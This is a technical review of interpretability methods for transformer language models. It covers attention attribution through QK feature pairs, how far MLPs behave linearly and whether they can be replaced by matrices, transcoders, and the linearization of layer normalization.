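With a multiple-choice question, the graph leaves out even more. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model selected 1945. When they investigated by hand, they found three features active on the correct answer, and interventions showed that these played a crucial role. The graph had left them out because they influenced the answer through attention.

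A weak edge can also mislead. In the graph for a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence on the completion "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention patterns. A reader of the graph cannot distinguish a word that acts this way from one that has no effect.

They picked case studies in which attention was not central to the computation, and report "many cases" in which freezing the patterns makes the graphs "essentially useless". This is their judgement rather than a measured share of prompts, but they have the most reason to defend the method. The limitation also applies to image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in one with the attention patterns cached as constants, and leaves explaining why the model attends where it does to future work.

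Restoring the QK term to the derivative doesn't solve the problem. Elhage and colleagues point out that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated, so the derivative with respect to its keys is small. A gradient method would therefore give little credit to "Aunt" just when the head relied on it most.

### Splitting scores into pairs of features

The scores before the softmax are easier to take apart than the attention weights, because they are bilinear. If the vectors at two tokens are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from the query side and one from the key side. Write $f_a$ for the activation of feature $a$ at the current token, $g_b$ for that of feature $b$ at the attended token, and $v_a$, $v_b$ for their directions. Each pair contributes

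$$\frac{f_a\, g_b\; v_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_b}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

and these terms add up to the score exactly, once one includes similar terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The cost is the number of terms: a hundred active features on each side make ten thousand pairs.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, analyzed GPT-2 in two steps. They first traced a prediction through a graph with fixed attention patterns, then selected the important heads and split their attention scores into contributions from pairs of query and key features. In the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM.", they studied a feature on the second "Web" that promotes "M". The first step showed that the largest contribution, 35% of the feature's activation, came from an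 "M" feature in the first block, mostly through an induction head in a later layer. In the second step, the leading pairs matched a "Web" feature on the query side with a "preceded by Web" feature on the key side. They traced the "preceded by Web" feature to a head that attends to the previous token, which completes the induction mechanism.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku and call the terms QK attributions. To find which heads to examine, they also compute each head's share of every edge in the graph. This is hard with transcoders, because the number of chains of heads that can connect two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They instead use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features, on the residual stream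 at every layer. Each edge then spans only one layer, so it can't pass through a chain of heads. This loses the exact linearity that transcoders provided for the MLPs.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the final token respond to whether the key token is a name and, more specifically, whether it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier, other heads move the information about "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. Their attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side paired with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

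To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where the selected heads computed their scores. The heads' values were unchanged, so the heads could still copy "Sally", but Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. This is much better evidence than the list of pairs alone, because the intervention changes the hypothesised cause of the attention without changing the information being copied.

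They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They hypothesize that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers compensate. When they froze the patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. So freezing changed the result in this case, and using a frozen model would have made the behaviour seem easier to disrupt than it is.

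In the multiple-choice prompt, the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. A constant bias on the query side makes them attend somewhat to correct answers in any text, and features that represent being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C, and report that the experiments supported it. They could not determine how the model computed that 1945 was correct, because large reconstruction errors obscured the inputs to the "correct answer" features.

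In one example, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and the differences between the two sets of inputs don't explain the different answers. But different heads carry the information in each case. "Concordance heads" attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance heads" do so when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues changed the answer from "Yes" to "No" by replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads. Here the comparison happens in the QK circuit, which a frozen graph treats as given.

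Other researchers have built similar tools for open models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which sparse substitutes replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs, and lists the feature pairs behind each attention node. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse. In one of its examples, a few heads convert "large" into "small", and the features behind one head's query include a feature for opposition or contrast. Kamath and colleagues found a comparable mechanism in Haiku, where suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model produce French synonyms of "petit" instead of "grand".

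### From one prompt to a general rule

An explanation of one attention weight may not describe what the head does elsewhere. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, returned to the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which it was most active. They think its general function is to find content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, but they are not fully convinced. Another head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and its QK attributions suggest it should do so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

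Luger and colleagues also found a head whose attention can't be explained by the words alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The pair of features that raised the attention score most was one for Ivory Coast in the query and one for Zambia in the key. An earlier head had attended from the "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at that position. This is another example of K-composition, this time in a large model. The later head appears to attend more strongly between places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

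A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into rank-one parts, and finds that those in attention layers typically span several heads. It describes the QK circuit as interactions between query parts and key parts. One such pair detects "it" followed by a form of a verb like "to be". Luger and colleagues suspect that large models also spread attention behaviours over several heads, but say they have no confirmed example of one that is hard to interpret in each head separately.

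### Competition inside the softmax

QK attributions explain scores, and a head's output depends on weights. Because the weights must sum to one, a high score matters only if the other tokens' scores are lower. Suppose a head chooses between two names. "Sally" has a score of 6, with 5 points from a pair of features that responds to any name and 1 point from a pair that responds to aunts. "Robert" has a score of 5, all of it from the pair for any name. The head puts a weight of 0.73 on "Sally". Removing the pair for any name takes 5 points from both tokens and leaves the weight at 0.73, whereas removing the pair for aunts reduces it to 0.5. A list sorted by size would put the pair for any name first, although it does nothing to separate the two names. (It would matter if the alternatives were ordinary words.)

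Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their method provides attributions for every position, including negative ones, but they had no automatic way to pick out the ones that decide the competition. Luger and colleagues still study one query and one key at a time, and write that they would miss any logic that depends on competition. For example, a head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind when it isn't, by giving the first kind higher scores. They don't know how often heads do this.

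Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, address the competition directly with a method called ACC++. For a head that attends from one token to another, they write the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. They use a singular value decomposition to split the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Each combination of an earlier component and a direction is a candidate cause, or "signal".

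They then estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, so a signal that raises all the scores equally counts as contributing nothing. The estimate uses integrated gradients, which average the derivative along a path from a baseline to the actual input, so it is less vulnerable to saturation than the derivative at the input alone. Finally, they remove the highest-ranked signals one at a time, recomputing the weight after each removal, until it falls below a threshold. Repeating the procedure for the heads that sent those signals gives a circuit for the whole prompt from a single ordinary run of the model.

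An earlier version of the method used a linear function in place of the softmax. Franco and colleagues compared the two versions on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". The newer version reduced the average circuit from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. The researchers attribute the reduction to both a more precise definition of a signal and the use of the true attention weight, so it isn't due to the softmax alone. The smaller circuits may be incomplete, because the method stops once it has removed enough signals to break the attention and may miss others that supported it.

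In GPT-2, the circuits differ according to which name comes first. The same head copies the answer in both cases, but it relies on different signals. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the copying head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Another language model judged these descriptions, and by that test 63% of the signals in GPT-2 were interpretable, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

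ACC++ can identify an MLP's output as a cause of attention, but it doesn't trace what led the MLP to produce that output. Any explanation that reaches an MLP therefore ends at its activation function.

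## How much of the MLP's nonlinearity a model uses

An MLP's activation function acts on thousands of numbers at once, 3,072 in each block of the smallest GPT-2. Each of these numbers, together with the weights that lead into and out of it, is a neuron. How close to linear a neuron is on ordinary text depends on how often it switches on and off.

### A matrix that changes with the input

The simplest activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If $x$ is the MLP's normalized input and we ignore the offsets, a ReLU MLP is

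$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, D(x)\, W_{\text{in}}\, x,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron whose input is positive and a 0 for every other neuron. A neuron that is on for every input contributes $w_{\text{out}}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$, which is a fixed matrix of rank one times $x$. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing. Let $\bar D$ contain the average of each diagonal entry over a dataset, so that a neuron that is on for 90% of inputs has an entry of 0.9. Then

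$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}} \bar D\, W_{\text{in}}\, x + W_{\text{out}}\big(D(x) - \bar D\big) W_{\text{in}}\, x.$$

The first term is linear. A neuron contributes to the second term only if its entry in $D(x)$ varies between inputs, so all of the MLP's nonlinearity comes from this variation.

GELU and SiLU fit the same form. For a neuron with input $u$, the entry of $D(x)$ is $\Phi(u)$ for GELU and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(u)$ for SiLU. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (Sabih, Hannig and Teich, 2026) treats ReLU, GELU and SiLU as one gate, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\tau u)$, with different sharpness $\tau$. SiLU has $\tau = 1$, GELU is close to $\tau = 1.7$, and ReLU is the limit as $\tau$ grows without bound. The frozen map and the tangent map are identical for ReLU until some neuron switches, but they differ for a smooth gate because $D(x)$ changes slightly whenever the input does.

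Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best linear fit for inputs that follow a normal distribution. Its matrix is $W_{\text{out}} S\, W_{\text{in}}$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ contains each neuron's average slope. A ReLU neuron has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so $S$ is exactly $\bar D$. Their experiments use images of handwritten digits, and the inputs to a language model's MLPs are not normally distributed, so studies of language models fit the matrix by regression instead. But the normal case shows which neurons a matrix can imitate. Here are three ReLU neurons whose inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and means of 2, 0 and −2:

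| Share of inputs on which the neuron is on | Slope of the best linear fit | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.98 | 99% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 73% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 9% |

A neuron that is nearly always off has a nearly constant output, but a matrix still approximates it poorly, because it captures almost nothing of what the neuron does on the few inputs where the neuron is active.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, fitted a linear map to the last MLP of the smallest GPT-2, then compared how often neurons were on for the 25% of tokens with the smallest error and the 5% with the largest. Seven neurons were on for 75 to 99% of the near-linear tokens but only 16 to 26% of the most nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123 was on for 0.4% of the near-linear tokens and 80.7% of the most nonlinear ones. Balogh chose these eight neurons out of 3,072 because they differed most between the groups,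 so some difference was guaranteed, but an untrained GPT-2 did not show the same pattern. The result fits the formula, which predicts that a fixed matrix works well on tokens that switch on the usual neurons and badly on tokens that switch them off.

### Gated MLPs have more than one frozen map

In a gated MLP, each neuron computes two projections of the input, $g = w_g \cdot x$ and $u = w_u \cdot x$, and outputs $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$. Suppose $g = 1$ and $u = 2$, so the output is 0.731 × 2 = 1.46. Golden's frozen map is $0.731u$, and the alternative, which holds $u$ and the sigmoid fixed, is $1.46g$. If $g$ doubles, the true output is 3.52, but the first map gives no change and the second gives 2.92. If $u$ doubles, the first map is exactly right and the second gives no change. Both maps are exact at the original input, and so is any weighted average of them, so there are infinitely many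 frozen maps, each of which attributes the output differently to $w_g$ and $w_u$.

With gating, an always-on neuron is no longer linear either. When $g$ is large and positive, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$, so the neuron outputs roughly the product $gu$, which is linear only if one of the two factors stays constant. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) similarly notes that, with ReLU, gating makes a piecewise linear MLP piecewise quadratic.

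Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, drop the activation function and keep only the product. The neuron's output is then $x^\top w_g w_u^\top x$, and only the symmetric part of the matrix $w_g w_u^\top$ affects it. Using the symmetric part gives the frozen map halfway between the two above, and the tangent map is exactly twice as steep as this frozen map. Pearce and colleagues can then use the weights alone to study how pairs of input directions interact.

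They also removed the SiLU from a trained model, TinyLlama, by replacing it with $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$ and lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of fine-tuning. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid is always one half, so the MLP's only remaining nonlinearity is the product of its two branches. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher (about 5% higher perplexity) than in a copy trained equally long with its SiLU intact, and the gap was still closing.

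Removing the activation functions raises perplexity much more when the MLP has no multiplication to keep it nonlinear. *AERO* (2024) trained Pythia-70M, which has ordinary MLPs, from scratch on computer code. Perplexity was about 26% higher without activation functions, even with softmax and layer normalization still in place. The models and data are too different for a precise comparison, but the multiplication seems to provide most of the nonlinearity in gated MLPs.

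### Replacing one MLP with a matrix

Training from scratch shows what a model can learn without nonlinear MLPs. To find out how much existing models rely on them, Balogh took six trained models and replaced MLPs, one at a time, with a matrix and an offset. Balogh fitted each matrix and offset to the MLP's normalized inputs and its outputs on 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fit used ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. Balogh then measured the model's perplexity on other text from the same collection. Layers are numbered from 0.

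| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest replacement | Most expensive replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | Layer 8, +1.6% | Layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | Layer 5, +0.38% | Layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | Layer 5, +8.6% | Layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | Layer 12, +3.1% | Layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | Layer 6, +7.4% | Layer 2, +31.7% |
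| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | Layer 10, +1.9% | Layer 0, +513% |

Among the layers tested, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have no middle layer whose replacement worsens performance by less than 4%, although Balogh writes that every model has such layers. The claim that most MLP computation is near-linear fits the two GPT-2 models best. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any layer from 7 to 15 also worsens performance by less than 4%.

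These figures are upper limits, since the regression minimizes the error in the MLP's output and another matrix might do less damage to the predictions. The 513% figure is especially suspect. Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the token's own embedding, which is the same every time that token appears. A sample of 10,000 tokens probably contains only two or three thousand different ones, and the regression fits 2,560 coefficients for each output. With about as many coefficients as distinct data points, a regression can fit its sample closely and fail badly on new tokens. Some of the damage may therefore come from a poor fit rather than from removing the MLP's nonlinearity.

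Whipp's independent measurements on Pythia-160M roughly agree with Balogh's for layer 2 but not for layer 0. Balogh's 117.9% for layer 2 is about 53 points of perplexity, and Whipp measured a rise of 56 points. For layer 0, Balogh's figure amounts to 8 points and Whipp's is 52. The two used different samples and sequence lengths, but the disagreement is large enough to be another reason for care with first-layer results.

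An MLP can be far from linear even if replacing it with a matrix barely raises the model's perplexity. In the middle of the smallest GPT-2, from the sixth block to the tenth, Whipp's best linear fits explain only 22 to 40% of the variance in the MLP's output. If a matrix can replace such an MLP with little effect, it may be because later layers make little use of what is lost. One way to check is to delete the MLP altogether and compare. If deletion raises perplexity by 3% and a matrix raises it by 2%, the matrix has preserved only a third of what the MLP was contributing. The effect of deletion can vary greatly between tokens. In Balogh's work on the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, it raised perplexity by 10.1% on tokens for which all seven of the usual neurons were on, and by 43.3% on tokens for which none were.

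Nor does a good fit guarantee a cheap replacement. In llama-160m, a small gated model, Whipp's linear map explains 96% of the variance of the first MLP, yet putting it into the model raises perplexity by 76 points. Variance is a misleading guide here because a few coordinates of the output vary far more than the rest. In the third MLP of the smallest GPT-2, the fit explains 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% for the median coordinate, because a single direction dominates the total. (Replacing that MLP is cheap all the same, which suggests that the dominant direction is also the one that matters to later layers.)

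Whipp found almost the same profile across blocks on Wikipedia, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of at least 0.95. The fitting method mattered much more than the choice of text. For the second MLP of the smallest GPT-2, 3,000 steps of gradient descent gave a linear map that explained about 25% of the variance, while the exact solution explained 95%. Training a linear replacement too briefly could therefore make an MLP look much more nonlinear than it is.

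What the linear map misses is hard to describe with a simple formula. Whipp added a limited number of products of input directions to the map, which explained less than one further percentage point of the variance in most blocks. Balogh tried polynomials of up to the seventh degree on two MLPs of the smallest GPT-2. On the most nonlinear tokens, they explained at most 26% of what the linear map had left over in the last MLP and 6% in the tenth. This is roughly what one would expect if the remainder came from many neurons switching at different thresholds, since low-degree polynomials approximate switches poorly.

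### A gate that chooses between the MLP and the matrix

Because the matrix is good enough for only some tokens, Balogh trained a gate to choose between the matrix and the MLP. Balogh computed the loss at every position with the MLP and with the matrix, then labeled the positions where the matrix increased the loss least, usually half of them, "linear OK". The gate is a logistic regression trained to predict this label from the MLP's input, with only one weight per coordinate and an offset. Gates with more parameters did not do consistently better in GPT-2 Medium.

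The gates are weak classifiers. Given one position of each kind, they rank the two correctly 54 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, in GPT-2 Medium they sent an average of 40% of positions to the matrix, and Balogh reports that perplexity rose by less than 1%. This works because most positions hardly need the MLP's nonlinearity. In layer 12, using the matrix increases the loss by 0.003 at the median position but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile, so a gate only has to keep some of the worst positions away from the matrix.

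The gate may contribute even less than this suggests. Using the matrix at every position in layer 8 makes the model 1.6% worse, so using it at a random 40% of positions would make the model only about 0.6% worse. At four layers, the gated model was slightly better than the original, by at most 0.10%. Balogh interprets this as overfitting in those layers' MLPs, but gains this small could easily be due to chance, because the evaluation used 12,000 tokens and Balogh picked the best of four gates for each layer.

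Balogh concludes that context determines whether a token needs the nonlinear MLP, although the gate at first appeared to separate function words, such as "the", from content words. To test what the gate responds to, Balogh split the MLP's input into the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers had added, then trained a separate gate on each part. In the last layer, the gate trained only on the added part ranked pairs correctly 60.5% of the time, almost as often as the full gate (60.9%). The gate trained only on the embedding did so 56.7% of the time.

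Earlier layers add information about the token itself as well as its context, and Balogh found that what they add is negatively correlated with the embedding. A gate that takes this added part as input can therefore still distinguish tokens to some extent. In layers 1 and 12, the embedding alone did nearly as well as the full input.

Knowing the token is of little use in predicting where the MLP's nonlinearity matters, and knowing the context helps only slightly more. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the MLP in layer 12 and found 149 of them in a different set of Wikipedia articles. Only 47 of those still met the criterion, and for 40 the matrix now did better than the MLP. The average gap in performance between the matrix and the MLP on each token had a correlation of 0.04 across the two sets. Some of this drop is to be expected, because Balogh selected the tokens for their high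 averages, which sometimes came from as few as ten occurrences. But thirteen features of the tokens, including frequency and part of speech, also explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the gap.

### Replacing many MLPs at once

Replacing several MLPs together raises perplexity more than the results for single MLPs would suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh found that replacing the MLP in any one layer from 2 to 15 raised perplexity by 1.6 to 2.5%. If these increases simply compounded, replacing four of the MLPs would raise perplexity by at most 10%, and replacing twelve by at most 35%. Balogh measured increases of 17.9% and 246%. One reason is that the replacements shift the inputs to later layers, as Salfati saw when replacing whole blocks. The MLPs may also be partly redundant, so that replacing any one of them does little damage as long as the others are intact.

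Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, replaced GELU in every MLP of Falcon-7B with a straight line fitted to its recorded inputs and outputs. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, fell from 75% to zero.

TARDIS replaces the activation function with a line only where the line fits well. About 65% of a neuron's inputs typically fall within a fifth of its range, so TARDIS fits a separate line to the busiest part of each neuron's range and merges the two MLP matrices into one. A small predictor then estimates which neurons have inputs outside the fitted part, and the system recomputes those neurons exactly. With 70% fewer MLP parameters, Falcon-7B scored 74.3% on LAMBADA, almost the same as the original model. With 80% fewer, it scored 61.7%. Most neurons are therefore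 close to linear most of the time, but the model depends on the exceptions.

OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, is an extreme case because about 95% of its neurons' inputs are negative. The best-fitting straight line is therefore close to zero. TARDIS raised this model's perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 10.9 to 11.1. This result doesn't show that a fixed matrix could replace the MLPs, because these neurons, like the rarely active neuron in the earlier table, affect the output mostly on the inputs where the line fits badly. Hu and colleagues also found that their method doesn't extend to gated MLPs, because expanding the product of two projections into a single table of coefficients would multiply Llama-2-7B's parameter count by 254.

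Other methods replace larger parts of a model and seem more successful. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev and Ali (2025) removed up to a quarter of several language models, put one linear map in place of the missing blocks, and kept about 90% of the models' benchmark performance without retraining. But a map for whole blocks includes the residual stream, so even the identity matrix would be a reasonable starting point. The result is better evidence that some blocks change the stream little than that their MLPs are close to linear. *From Layers to Submodules* (2026) fits separate low-rank linear maps to selected attention layers and MLPs. It justifies the linear form by citing the near-linearity that Razzhigaev and colleagues found from one layer to the next, but their score also includes the stream.

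### Were the replaced MLPs harmful?

Balogh makes the stronger claim that some of GPT-2 Medium's middle MLPs were "actively harmful". The evidence is a fine-tuning experiment in which Balogh replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 with fixed matrices and trained the rest of the model on WikiText-103 for 2,000 steps. The replacement raised perplexity from 22.98 to 27.09, but training then lowered it to 20.64, 10.2% below the original.

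GPT-2's original training data did not include Wikipedia, so training on Wikipedia should improve its predictions of Wikipedia text, with or without its MLPs. The relevant comparison is therefore with a model that kept its MLPs and received the same fine-tuning, which improved by 14.8% in Balogh's control experiment. The model with four matrices in place of MLPs improved by only 13.5%, even after further training, which leaves its perplexity about 1.5% higher than the control's. This difference is remarkably small, since the replacement alone had raised perplexity by 17.9%. The remaining layers evidently learned to compensate for most of the loss.

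Only a gated version beat the control, by 17.3%. Balogh took the fine-tuned model, restored the four MLPs alongside the matrices, and trained gates to mix the two. On average, the gates gave the MLPs a weight of about 36%. This model still uses the MLPs that were supposed to be harmful, and it has four matrices and 262,000 gate parameters that the control lacks. At most, the result shows that a mixture works better than the MLPs alone. To support the claim that the MLPs are harmful, one would have to show that the control still did worse when given the same matrices and gates alongside full-strength MLPs.

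The same problem affects Balogh's finding that five layers can become linear "at zero cost", because the model with matrices had received some fine-tuning and the original had not. Whipp shows how large this effect can be. After replacing the second MLP of the smallest GPT-2 with a matrix, Whipp trained only that matrix on Wikipedia text for 200 steps, and perplexity ended 6.9 points below that of the original model. But when Whipp gave the original MLP the same training, perplexity fell by 20.7 points.

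Results on fiction also count against the claim. On LAMBADA, Balogh's model with four matrices had 38.6% higher perplexity than the original after fine-tuning. Balogh attributes the increase to specialization in Wikipedia text rather than to the matrices. However, perplexity was already 36.7% higher before fine-tuning, when the matrices were the only change.

### Transcoders keep a simpler nonlinearity

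If a matrix can't stand in for most MLPs, researchers who want to trace a computation through them need a substitute that is nonlinear but easier to understand. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a transcoder, which is itself a ReLU MLP, usually with far more neurons than the original:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

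They train it on the inputs and outputs of the original MLP, with the loss

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x).$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalizes activity, so only a few neurons are active for any one token. The transcoder's neurons are its features. Each has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

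In the original MLP, the effect of one direction on another passes through thousands of neurons, and the slope of each depends on the input. A transcoder makes this much simpler. Feature $i$ in an early layer contributes

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer, directly through the residual stream. Only the activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the text. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ comes from the weights, so it describes the connection between the two features for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues apply the same idea to the token embeddings to see which tokens would directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that it detects Polish surnames.

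Dunefsky and colleagues also compared a transcoder with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same MLP's inputs. Without knowing which method each feature came from, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features interpretable. So transcoders did not seem to sacrifice interpretability for simpler connections. Transcoders still only approximate the MLP, and the researchers measure the error by substituting the transcoder for the MLP and recording the change in the model's loss.

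A transcoder's only nonlinearity is its ReLU, and the penalty on activity makes that ReLU more important. A transcoder also has the form $W_{\text{dec}} D(x) W_{\text{enc}} x$, apart from offsets, but most entries of $D(x)$ are zero on any given token. Its features therefore resemble the neuron in the table that is on for 2% of inputs, the kind that a linear map approximates worst. In return, a reader has to consider only a few active features at a time and can often say what each one detects.

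Those switches can still mislead. Suppose a feature has an offset of −4 and receives contributions of 3 and 2 from two earlier features, so its activation is 1. Removing either contribution makes the total negative and switches the feature off. With an offset of −1, the contributions would be the same, but the feature would stay on if either were removed. Anyone who reads a graph of such contributions, like those of Ameisen and colleagues, therefore also needs to know how far each feature is from its threshold.

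The contributions also depend on $\sigma$, which varies with the text. Layer normalization divides the residual stream by $\sigma$ before a later transcoder reads it, so the true contribution is $z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)/\sigma$, which shrinks whenever the rest of the stream grows.

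## What layer normalization does and why its effect is usually small

Layer normalization divides every contribution to the stream by the same $\sigma$, so it links all the parts of a token's vector. But $\sigma$ is only one number per token, and it hardly changes when a small vector is added to the stream, unless that vector points in roughly the same direction as the stream or the opposite direction.

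### Folding everything except σ

Write $c = x - \bar{x}$ for the centred vector. If we ignore the tiny constant $\epsilon$, $\sigma$ is the length of $c$ divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{c}{\|c\|} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

Zhang and Sennrich introduced the second version in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). Without the learned scale $\gamma$ (the gain) and shift $\beta$ (the bias), every output has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 27.7 in the smallest GPT-2. Normalization keeps only the vector's direction, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged.

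A matrix always reads the output, whether to compute queries, keys, values, an MLP's inputs or the logits. Call that matrix $W$ and its offset $b$, and let $P = \mathrm{Id} - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Then

$$W\Big(\gamma \odot \frac{Px}{\sigma} + \beta\Big) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P\big)\,x + \big(W\beta + b\big).$$

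The matrix and offset in brackets are constants, so researchers can compute them once after training and use them in place of $W$ and $b$, which they call folding. Centring still affects $\sigma$, which depends on the centred vector. Applying $P$ to everything that writes to the stream removes the need for a separate centring step. The model's predictions stay the same, because every normalization would have subtracted the mean anyway. $\sigma$ is then the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, therefore treats LayerNorm and RMSNorm as the same operation, a division by $\sigma$.

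In most models, centring changes the vectors very little. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and measured the angle between each token's vector and $\mathbf{1}$ before normalization. The average was about 90 degrees in every model except GPT-2 XL, so the entries already had a mean near zero. Random directions gave similar angles, so $\mathbf{1}$ does not seem to be special.

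Centring may still help during training. In *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with vectors of only 8 entries to find the most frequent token in a sequence. The model needed three times as many steps without centring. Both versions still learned the task, as one would expect if centring is linear and other matrices can perform the same operation.

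### The tangent map loses one direction

Suppose the input changes by a small amount $\delta x$, so that the centred vector changes by $\delta c = P\,\delta x$. The quotient rule gives

$$\delta\Big(\frac{c}{\sigma}\Big) = \frac{\delta c}{\sigma} - \frac{c\,\delta\sigma}{\sigma^2}.$$

Since $\sigma^2 = c \cdot c/d$, the change in $\sigma$ is $\delta\sigma = c \cdot \delta c/(d\sigma)$. Substituting this, and writing $\hat{u} = c/\|c\|$ for the direction of the centred vector, we get

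$$\delta\Big(\frac{c}{\sigma}\Big) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(\delta c - \hat{u}\,(\hat{u} \cdot \delta c)\big) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(\mathrm{Id} - \hat{u}\hat{u}^\top)\,P\,\delta x.$$

The frozen map gives $\frac{1}{\sigma}P\,\delta x$. The tangent map differs only by the factor $\mathrm{Id} - \hat{u}\hat{u}^\top$, which removes the part of the change along $\hat{u}$ and leaves the other $d - 2$ directions unchanged. *KiteNorm* (2026) proves that $(\mathrm{Id} - \hat{u}\hat{u}^\top)P$ is an orthogonal projection, so apart from the division by $\sigma$, the tangent map never lengthens a change.

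*Transforming Rank* (2026) uses the difference to separate two effects of normalization on training. It defines a "detached rescaling" that divides by the same scale as RMSNorm but treats the scale as a constant when computing gradients. Its outputs are identical to RMSNorm's, and its derivative is the frozen map.

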